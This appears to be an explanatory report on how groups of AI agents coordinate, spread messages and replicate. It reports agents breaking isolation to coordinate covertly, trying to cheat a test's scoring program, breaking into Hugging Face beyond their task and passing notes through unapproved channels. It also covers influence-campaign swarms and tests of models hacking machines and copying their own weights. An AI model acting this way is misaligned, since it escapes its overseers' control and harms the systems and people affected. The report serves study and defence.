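In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit particular faults in software, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Without permission, about 1,200 of them began leaving each other messages in a store of software packages that they could all reach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how they worked together. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

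Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. Three hours later, the number of agents had risen only to 76. A rumour would have spread much faster at this stage, but agents on the board had no easy way to tell outsiders about it. Newcomers had to find the board on their own, and many more did when OpenAI started further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July.

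Most of the agents that found the board were stuck on their tasks. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. According to OpenAI's technical report, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with more tokens for reasoning were also more likely to join. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of the total.

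By the end of 13 July the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 60 each. Of the messages that METR could classify, just over half shared information or ideas and just over a quarter were questions or requests. About 5% dealt with coordination, such as plans and assignments.

METR often saw agents understand messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. For example, the message that started the board contained little more than a task name and a request for ideas. METR suggests that agents running the same model on similar tasks already have much of the context they need. This somewhat supports the premise that copies of a model misunderstand each other less than people do, though METR did not test that premise.

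### Assignments, mailboxes and files

About ten hours after the board began, its founder met an agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent this agent a compressed file of its notes, and the agent became the board's most important early coordinator. It issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from around a fifth to about a twentieth as other coordinators took over.

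The agents that accepted this coordinator's assignments often passed on parts of the work. METR checked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the coordinator. With such a small sample, the true share could be about 15% to 50%. One agent therefore had a lot of influence, but most assignments came from others.

The board quickly became hard to read. Within a day, its list of entries grew to 14 megabytes, or roughly 3.5 million tokens, more than three times the context window of most leading models. One agent responded by creating a mailbox, a separate folder where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later another agent created one, apparently without having seen the first. A third mailbox appeared eight hours after that, and another agent saw it and copied the idea within seven minutes. METR counts about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes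 by 13 July. The slow start was probably due more to agents not noticing mailboxes than to difficulty understanding them.

Agents also shared files by splitting them into pieces, about 180 per file on average. METR identified 5,855 files and could decode 4,489 of them, or 77%. Losing one piece in 700 at random would be enough to make about 23% of files undecodable, but some files were incomplete because agents stopped before sending every piece.

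### False information on the board

Copying information accurately doesn't help if the information is wrong. Most of the work on the board was an attempt to cheat on the test. After reading a research paper about the test, the agents concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers. The founder passed this belief on to the coordinator, and hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way around a check that, according to METR, OpenAI had never used. Discussion was unlikely to correct the mistake, since most of the agents ran the same model and relied on the same paper.

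Smaller mistakes spread too. The agents wanted to know when the system would next restart their virtual machines, and one announced a time based on very little evidence. No restart came, and others soon pointed this out. Another agent later persuaded others to bring their plans forward with a similar prediction, which was also wrong.

In other cases the board stopped agents from repeating a mistake. When one agent volunteered for a risky experiment and then went silent, within about ten minutes others began warning everyone not to try the same thing.

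Any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Nineteen agents then began using cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that a message comes from whoever holds a particular key. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### What the agents did with the information

On 11 July, agents on the board began a new project, a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part before they lost access two days later. METR looked at 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the project began. More than 90% joined, although some may have done so only briefly. Within about half a day, most of the board's messages were about the project.

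A company can also move 500 people to a new project in a day, but its managers can order them to go, and no agent had that authority. METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting to learn about the scoring program and only 25 as mentioning an assignment or a division of labour. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they read the same news on the board and wanted the same thing. So many reacted in the same way because the agents were similar.

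The agents also got in each other's way. The coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts". To avoid conflicts, agents posted HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a plan. This sometimes worked well. When a shared file disappeared and the agent in charge of it didn't respond, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file with a copy. The agent in charge thanked the teammate when it returned. But other agents ignored holds, and one gave everyone only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead.

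By 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scoring program, which was their main goal. They might have found one with more time. Many of them, including the main coordinators of the new project, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the board ended their runs.

METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running single agent probably would not have. One reason is that agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task and whose results only the others could use. METR didn't notice any agents using the others' work without contributing, which fits the premise that copies have no private interests, though some volunteers agreed only under pressure. But METR says it's hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

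That doubt seems justified, because METR studied only agents that had used the board, with no isolated agents for comparison. METR also relied on AI agents to read most of the records, and warns that those readers may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the activity was.

The agents already had experience sharing information. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and its review found that some had also learned during training to exchange notes through channels it had not approved. In May, agents had already left each other messages in the same kind of package store. The incident is therefore good evidence of what agents can do when they have practised sharing information and are stuck on similar problems, but weaker evidence about agents in general.

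### Two million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for more than two million AI agents, which have no common task. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such a large crowd would solve problems together without anyone organising it. They created agents that posed as ordinary members and posted three kinds of problem.

| Problem | Posts | Posts with no outside reply | Results |
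|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | Right answers to 4 questions |
| Simple sums, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts right |
| Counting, where each reply gives the next number | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies right |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 15.7% of the exam questions on its own, about 80 times as many as the whole network. Nearly all of this gap arose because most questions received no comments. On the 35 that did, the network found four right answers, GPT-5.2 five and Sonnet 4.6 seven, but with so few questions these differences could easily be chance. Still, there was no sign that discussion helped. About three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and judging each thread as a whole gave only three right answers.

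To solve a sum, an agent had to combine facts from several other agents' comments. Agents that tried almost always succeeded, so the sums show more clearly that the problem was getting agents to take part.

The paper concludes that collective intelligence does not emerge from scale alone, which is a good reason not to assume that a crowd of agents will organise itself. But the researchers didn't test people, most of whom would also ignore a stranger's exam question on a social network. The result is also weak evidence about how a swarm behaves when its owner gives it a job.

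News could probably reach much of Moltbook quickly. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) reports Williams and Ferdinand's finding that almost all its active agents become connected within a day. However, the agents respond to each other far less often than people do on Reddit or Bluesky. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that only about 1% of links go both ways, and that half the accounts were active for less than two and a half minutes during the 12 days it covers. Replies rarely get replies, and Li and colleagues found that popular posts attracted more agents without leading to much longer conversations.

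Researchers disagree about whether these agents influence each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the agents ignored feedback and didn't adapt to those they interacted with. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes and adopted the customs of their communities. Hostile comments early in a thread also made later ones more hostile.

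Both could be partly right if agents react to the thread in front of them but carry little of it into the next one. This would make sense for agents whose weights stay fixed and who remember only what they write down. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, found a similar pattern in almost 2.9 million posts. Negative posts drew many more replies, but most of the replies were neutral, and negativity showed little sign of spreading from one day to the next.

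Influence is also hard to measure among agents that think alike. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) looks for phrases of two to five words that at least two agents used and treats the earliest post as the source. This method would make the 18 Anthropic agents that called their code "mvp-game-loop" look like one agent's idea spreading to 17 others. The benchmark also estimates whether agents with more exposure to a phrase adopt it sooner, which is a better test of influence.

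### Facts that only one agent knows

Agents in a small group with a shared task talk to each other, but they can still leave out important facts. Anthropic tested this with hidden profiles, which are tasks where a group has to pool what each member knows. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two investments, and then voted. Anthropic ran the task 400 times with each model.

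In groups running Mythos 5, a majority chose the right option about 85% of the time, compared with between 17% and 36% for the other models. Four agents that each tossed a coin would have reached a correct majority 31% of the time, since they would often tie. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the choices themselves were easy.

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) found the same weakness in 15 older models. Across 65 tasks, groups whose members each held only some of the facts were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. People also do poorly on such tasks, but on three of them discussion raised the accuracy of human groups from 13% to 39%, compared with 1% to 23% for groups running GPT-4.1.

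The researchers then changed how the agents communicated, to find out whether the agents were failing to share the facts or failing to use them. The table gives the success rates on 18 of the tasks.

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24% | 71% |
| Structured exchange, then a vote | 80% | 73% |
| Every agent first states all its facts | 93% | 98% |

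Once the facts had been shared, the agents nearly always used them correctly, but in free discussion they tended to repeat what everyone already knew and agree too soon. Asking GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised their success on three tasks to only 47%. In the structured exchange, each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, it summed up the best evidence and what was still uncertain.

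Sharing every fact is practical in a small swarm, because a developer can require agents to write a complete list and they can read it in seconds. But when the agents' notes no longer fit in one context window, they have to choose what to share, and an agent may not know which of its facts is decisive.

Larger groups may also benefit less from free discussion. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's success by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. This trend is uncertain because the larger groups had different tasks, with only five tasks per group size.

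Newer models and better training may solve much of the problem. Mythos 5 did far better than the other models in Anthropic's test, and Jha and colleagues trained small models that almost always announced what they knew.

### Deciding whom to believe

An agent that accepts every message will adopt its teammates' mistakes. To test this, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see, using reports from four scouts, which were simple scripts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Their reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar when two others contradicted it, but nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable.

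As the liar lied more often, Sonnet models' accuracy at choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to the score of an ideal agent that had identified the liar.

Anthropic points out that the two tests call for opposite behavior. An agent that distrusts any claim made by only one agent will resist the lying scout but will also dismiss the one teammate with the decisive fact. Li, Naito and Shirado's experiments show how much the right balance depends on the model. On a few of their tasks, telling one agent in four to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

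However, agents can treat a liar's reports differently from a hidden fact. The liar's reports conflict with what other scouts observed, whereas a hidden fact may conflict only with the option the group prefers. An agent that checks each report against the other reported facts, and pays less attention to how many teammates favour each option, could reject the lie and still accept the hidden fact. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests a model can learn to do this.

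People also judge a source by its record, but Anthropic notes that agents usually have no reputation to lose. Signatures like those on OpenAI's message board could help, because an agent can earn a reputation only if others can tell which messages it wrote.

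## Spreading messages among people

An agent can read a message moments after another agent sends it, but a person may not look at their phone for hours and may then scroll past the message. How fast a swarm's message spreads among people depends mostly on how much people read and whom they trust, rather than on how fast the agents write.

### Limited attention and trust

At 238 words a minute, someone who spends an hour a day reading social media can read about 360 posts of 40 words. Ten thousand agents, each writing 80 tokens a second, could produce 15,000 such posts every second. If a campaign wrote 1% of the posts a person might see, that person would read three or four of them a day. If the campaign then wrote 100 times as many and the platform showed all posts equally often, the person would read about 180 a day. Increasing the campaign's output another hundredfold would not quite double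 that number, because the person can still read only 360 posts. Platforms also rank posts and people choose whom to follow, so most of the extra posts would probably go unread.

People must also care enough to pass a message on. Each member of MIT's balloon team recruited only 0.80 others on average. A swarm might contact ten times as many people at the start, but it would recruit ten times as many members only if people trusted its invitations as much as a friend's. Raising the average from 0.80 to 0.90 would double the team's total membership with the same number of initial contacts, but agents can't raise it just by writing faster.

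### The argument about malicious swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in *Science*, argue that AI removes several limits on human-run influence campaigns. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keeps lasting identities and memories
- coordinates towards shared goals while varying its tone and content
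- adapts in real time to how people and platforms respond
- needs little human oversight
- can work across several platforms

Older networks of automated accounts repeat messages on fixed schedules to make a topic look popular. Platforms often detect them because the accounts behave too much alike to be independent. AI agents could use different slang, profile pictures and posting times, and spend months in an online community before mentioning politics.

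The article's main example of an older campaign is the one Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as a sign that cost and slow revision limit human operators. But if the campaign had little effect because few people saw or believed its posts, cheaper posts alone would not have helped much.

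Testing messages might help more. The article suggests that swarms with enough feedback could run millions of small tests, each comparing versions of a message, and spread the winners. Agents can write the versions in seconds, but each test still needs people to react to them. If 2% of readers share one version and 2.4% share another, a standard test needs about 21,000 readers per version to detect the difference reliably. A million such tests would need about 42 billion views. Detecting a version that doubles the rate to 4% takes only about 1,100 readers per version. Testing could help a swarm find a few much better messages quickly, but finding small improvements would take a huge audience. The winner would also be the message people share most, which may not be the one that changes their minds.

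### The Southern California simulation

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) used 50 agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B, to simulate a campaign on a network modelled on X. Ten were operators who had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's views and half against them.

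The researchers tested three levels of coordination. At the lowest, operators knew only their goal. At the next, they also knew who their teammates were. At the highest, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed strategies, and an orchestrator chose the five most popular. The researchers ran three 50-round simulations at each level.

| Average result | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning |
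|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The paper emphasises that operators coordinated almost as well when they knew their teammates as when they planned together. This holds for how they supported each other, but less so for their effect on the audience, where knowing teammates produced about 60% of the gain in re-shares by ordinary users and planning produced the rest. Neither brought the operators a more varied audience.

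Most of the mutual support appeared even when operators knew only their goal. These operators directed 82% of their re-shares to each other, compared with the 18% expected if they had chosen accounts at random. They ran on the same model and promoted the same hashtag, so they could support each other without knowing they were a team.

The paper says that no operators received explicit guidelines for coordinating, but according to its appendix, operators who knew their teammates were given "explicit instructions for coordination". Some of the improvement may therefore have come from being told to cooperate, not just from knowing who the teammates were.

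The operators also did little to hide their coordination. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the similarity between their posts averaged about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary users. Agents would need more than a shared goal and a list of teammates to maintain the lasting, varied identities that Schroeder and colleagues fear. In *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, Ballon (2026) reports that the researchers advise platforms to look for accounts that share the same content and quickly reinforce one another.

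### What a simulated audience can show

No people took part in the simulation. More than 80% of the sympathetic users adopted the hashtag after seeing at most ten of the operators' posts, but these users were copies of the model that wrote the posts. A random number with a threshold of 0.5 determined which actions they took. Their instructions described them as people already discussing the topic, though many real users would never have joined the discussion.

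The operators also made up a fifth of the network, whereas a swarm of 10,000 on a platform with 100 million users would make up 0.01%. Ballon reports that the researchers later found consistent results with 500 agents, which makes it less likely that the small network explains how the operators behaved. However, the audience in the larger test still consisted of language models, not people.

The simulation is therefore useful evidence about how agents promote each other's posts, but weak evidence about persuasion. The paper notes that using a hashtag does not necessarily mean supporting the campaign. Results also varied considerably across the three runs at each level. When the agents had only a shared goal, the proportion of posts containing the hashtag had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, more than the gain from joint planning.

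*IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) describes a much larger simulator, tested with up to 100,000 agents. It records which messages each simulated user sees and how that user's beliefs then change, but the beliefs are variables that the researchers set up. Such a simulator can help platforms test ways of detecting a campaign. To predict a campaign's effect on voters, researchers would first have to check that the simulated users react as real people do. As a step toward this, Orlando and colleagues plan to base their operators on data from real campaigns.

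### Campaigns on real platforms

By 2025, governments and companies appeared to be using AI for more than writing posts. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), leaked documents suggested that the Chinese company GoLaxy was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

The closest known cases to malicious swarms became public in September 2026, when the *New York Times* published *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* by Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026). US officials and security researchers told the newspaper that hundreds of agents had opened fake accounts and filled them with political posts. The agents used Chinese open models, which operators can run on their own computers, where no AI company can shut them down. The agents handled every stage of the campaigns, including coordinating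 the messages, though coordination could mean anything from exchanging discoveries to following the same instructions. The sources called the campaigns crude.

In the Iranian campaign, agents posed as ordinary Americans and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. A reprint of the newspaper's report, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), says that nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts, though a follower may never see a given post, let alone believe it. Skai.gr's *Meta* (2026), a Greek news article, describes an Iranian network of only dozens of fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram. If most of the 80,000 followed those accounts, they averaged at least several hundred followers each, and perhaps a few thousand. A few accounts with willing followers may be more useful to a campaign than thousands that people ignore.

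The Israeli company IntelEye had far more accounts but apparently less success. Its co-founder said the company bought 10,000 accounts and gave agents control of them, but only about 1,000 worked, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*. The agents commented on posts to increase engagement but, he said, were not very successful. The company says this was defensive research and that it doesn't run influence campaigns, so it may have an interest in playing down the results. The failure of about nine in ten accounts suggests that working accounts were harder to get than text to post.

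Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in October, in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), that there was still "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. This is compatible with the newspaper's findings because the researchers distinguish swarms from AI-assisted writing and from centrally managed networks of fake people. An autonomous campaign may open accounts and post for months without adapting to its audience. Campaigns that people supervise are clearly feasible already, and two of them had more visible effects than any agent-run campaign.

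### Two campaigns that people directed

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose operators had used ChatGPT. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, according to Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

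The Russian campaign ran a supposed think tank in Latin America under a fake director. Local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, wrote most of its material. During protests in Bolivia, the campaign released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim.

The Iranian campaign invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized news outlets. Many of the articles drew few comments or reactions, even though they appeared in publications that readers already knew.

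Both campaigns used AI to support a human operation that relied on employees or editors whom people had some reason to trust. The campaigns may not be typical, because OpenAI can see how people use its own products but not what they do with open models. The ratings measure how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. A government's denial is good evidence that officials took a rumour seriously, but it doesn't show how many people believed it.

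### Whether more messages persuade more people

There is good evidence that AI helps campaigns produce more content. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production, whereas researchers had also expected it to make campaigns more sophisticated. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in data from the 2024 US presidential election. The *Science* article cites *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a study of a Russia-linked propaganda site, as evidence that AI can expand output without making it less credible.

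None of this shows that the campaigns change more minds. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question. The 2016 Russian campaign is a reason for doubt, since its content had no detectable effect even though some users saw a lot of it.

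Schroeder replies that the danger comes less from the amount of false content than from "synthetic consensus", the illusion that everyone agrees (quoted in UBC Science, *AI swarms could hijack democracy—without anyone noticing*, 2026). In the *Science* article, he and his colleagues argue that people often follow their peers more than the evidence, and that a crowd's judgement is useful only if its members judge independently.

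Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that strangers who comment on such claims are right 60% of the time. One supporting comment should raise the reader's confidence to 60%. Ten from independent strangers, with none against, should raise it to 98%, because each multiplies the odds by 1.5. If one operator wrote all ten, they are no stronger evidence than one comment, but the reader can't tell that they came from the same source.

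This answers the objection about volume well, because ten comments in one discussion might have more effect than a million posts that nobody reads. But the comments work only if readers notice them and believe different people wrote them. Kevin Leyton-Brown, who co-wrote the article, expects people to trust unknown voices on social media less as swarms emerge. This would weaken false consensus, but it would also make it harder for genuine grassroots campaigns to be heard. People can run several fake accounts too, so agents' main advantage is that they do it more cheaply.

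Conversation may be a better use of an agent's speed. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (2026), Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand discuss research in which chatbots durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories and shifted voters' preferences between candidates. A person who held ten-minute conversations for eight hours every day would need almost six years to complete 100,000. Ten thousand agents could do it in under two hours if enough people were willing to talk. That would be a large advantage over a human team, but the agents would not need to communicate with each other, so independent agents might do as well as a swarm.

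The number of copies of a message may also matter more when software collects them. The *Science* article describes a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors. The articles are probably meant for the software that collects text for training language models. If a model learns the false stories, it could repeat them to people who would never have visited the websites, and who may trust a chatbot's answer more than a stranger's post.

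## Copying and spreading software

Software can spread much faster than a message among people because a computer can run a program without understanding or believing it. "Spreading" can mean three things: an operator can start more copies of an agent or update all of them at once, agents can pass tools and code to one another, and a program can make working copies of itself on other machines without permission. Operators copy and update agents every day, while the best-documented cases of AI models replicating themselves come from tests.

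### Copying and updating by an operator

A fairly large open model takes up about 119 gigabytes, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. A connection of one billion bits a second can transfer it in 16 minutes. Starting from one server, if every server with the file sends it to one new server each round, 1,024 servers have it after ten rounds, or about two hours and 40 minutes. The new copies need no practice, and OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained model while they were working on the Navier–Stokes problem.

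A new employee often takes months to become fully productive, and a surgeon trains for more than a decade. New practices also spread slowly among trained people. By one often-quoted estimate, medical research takes an average of 17 years to reach ordinary practice. Much of that time goes into finding out whether a treatment works, and AI companies also have to test a new model before they switch to it, so a fairer comparison starts after testing. A hospital may need weeks or months to train its staff in a treatment it has already accepted, while a company may need only hours to install a model it has already tested.

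Independent agents have this advantage as much as a swarm does. Mistakes also spread just as fast. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but the update had already crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Updating a few agents first reduces this risk but slows the rollout.

### Sharing tools and code between agents

An agent that writes a useful tool can post it in a shared store, as agents did on OpenAI's accidental message board, and other agents can use it within minutes. Independent agents can't share tools this way. Programmers have shared code online for decades, and a person can install a colleague's program about as fast as an agent can. Agents are faster mainly at writing the tool and reading its instructions.

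Harmful text can spread the same way. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which a piece of text copied itself between AI applications without copying the models that read it. Software can also copy itself without containing a model. Agents in Anthropic's conflict test wrote software of this kind to protect their work.

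### When copies multiply

Nobody decides in advance how many copies a self-replicating program will make. Its growth depends on the reproduction number, a term from the study of epidemics. For software, it is the average number of successors each copy produces before someone removes it. Starting with 100 copies, the number in each generation would be:

| Generation | 1.5 successors each | 0.8 successors each |
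|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 80 |
| 5 | 759 | 33 |
| 10 | 5,767 | 11 |

At 0.8, the same number as for MIT's balloon team, the program dies out after about 500 copies in total, however long it runs.

The reproduction number is roughly the number of attempts a copy makes each day, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the number of days before the copy is removed. If a copy makes one attempt a day, succeeds 10% of the time and survives for 15 days, it produces 1.5 new copies on average. If defenders find each copy after eight days, it produces 0.8. If they instead repair enough machines to halve the success rate, it produces 0.75. Both results are below one, so defenders can stop the number of copies from growing without catching every copy.

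Several things keep the number low for an AI model:

- **Computing power.** The models that copied themselves in Air and colleagues' tests needed one or two data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which most computers don't have.
- **Access.** A copy has to break into a suitable machine or open an account with a company that rents them out.
- **Money.** If a machine costs $2 an hour to rent, each copy has to earn $48 a day or use stolen computing power.
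- **Patching.** Each repaired fault leaves fewer machines to break into.
- **Detection.** A large model produces a lot of network traffic when it moves and uses a lot of computing power when it runs, and either can give it away.

Growth also slows as a program runs out of targets. A program that starts with 1.5 successors per copy stops growing once a third of the vulnerable machines are repaired or already have it, because a third of its attempts then fail.

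The reproduction number doesn't measure speed. Two programs can both average 1.5 successors per copy, but if one takes an hour per generation and the other a month, defenders have far less time to respond to the first.

### Worms and adaptive agents

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a small program that copied itself across the internet. By the usual estimate, it reached about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 connected computers within a day. The Morris worm couldn't learn or plan. It kept copying itself onto machines that already had it, until many of them became too slow to use.

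Later worms spread much faster. In 2003 the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm, which was only 376 bytes long, at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached most of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Software therefore doesn't need intelligence to spread fast. A large AI model would be hard to copy that quickly because its file is about 300 million times as big.

An ordinary worm depends on faults its author knew about, so it stops spreading once people repair them. An adaptive agent could look for a different weakness on each machine and change its approach when defenders respond. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* (Mogensen, June 2026) reports on a research prototype that learns as it spreads. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) describes how such malware could make decisions that human hackers usually make, though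 experts disagreed about how alarmed people should be.

A model that can adapt may be more likely to succeed each time it tries to copy itself, but it needs a powerful machine, so it has fewer places to spread. A smaller model could run on more machines but would probably fail more often. Anthropic warned in October 2026 that small models may soon be able to copy themselves onto smart televisions and household appliances, according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the threat as less novel than it seems.

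### Early replication tests

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models' ability to replicate themselves, for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It divided replication into four parts: getting money and computing power, copying out a model's weights, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. The test had 86 tasks in 20 groups.

Models could rent machines, write programs that spread themselves and copy out model weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial companies require, or to set up copies that would last. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task groups. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once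 in ten.

Scores then rose quickly. On 11 of the 20 groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models passed 60% by summer 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models were best at getting money and computing power, and weaker at setting up copies and keeping them running. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a model has to complete every step without anyone noticing. If each of four steps works 60% of the time, all four work 13% of the time.

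### Replication from end to end

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an agent could complete the whole process of breaking into another machine, installing a model there and getting it to respond. The researchers told the agents to do this, and each target had one easily exploited flaw and no defences. The open Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

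| Agent | Model copied | Attempts that produced a working copy | Average attempts per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 33% | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first machine | itself | 19% | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second machine | itself | 9% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third machine | itself | 6% | 17 |

The percentages leave out attempts in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it produced a copy in only 15% of all its attempts.

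Success rates rose quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, and the version released nine months later succeeded 81% of the time. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33% in seven months. Breaking into a machine was usually easier than copying the model. On the first machine, Qwen3.5-122B gained full control in 64% of attempts, but the agent it started to do the copying found the model's files in only 26%.

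The last column shows how many attempts a copy would need, on average, to replace itself before someone removed it. Three is a low number, but it applies only to undefended machines with an easily exploited fault. Opus 4.6's strong result wouldn't carry over to the next generation, because the copy it made was a Qwen model, a much weaker attacker. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from one machine to the next, but each machine had a different fault, so the later ones may have been harder to attack.

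In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Reaching all three took two hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per machine, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The demonstration showed that a copy can make further copies, but not that the number of copies would grow, since each made only one and the researchers provided every target.

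The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. But it covers only two studies on this question, RepliBench and another from 2025, and neither tested the whole process. The newer results are stronger evidence that models can replicate, at least in easy conditions.

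### How far the tests apply to real networks

Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks the world is rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and thinks even moderate monitoring could make the outcome look far less frightening. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted by Live Science, thinks a model as powerful as Mythos can't feasibly replicate for now because it needs so much computing power.

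O'Reilly's objection is weaker now than it was in May. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four companies reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown faults in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Access therefore limits the strongest models much less than it did in 2025.

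Limited computing power, the risk of detection and the security around model weights still make it hard for agents to copy themselves. OpenAI encrypts Astra's files and monitors its use within the company. An agent could copy only the software around a model and keep using the model on the company's servers, but the company could then stop every copy by cutting off access. If the agent runs on an open model and copies the weights too, no company can stop every copy this way.

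A test in which the agent also had to survive would give a better estimate of the reproduction number. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a setup closer to this, in which an automated process keeps shutting down the services an agent has started.

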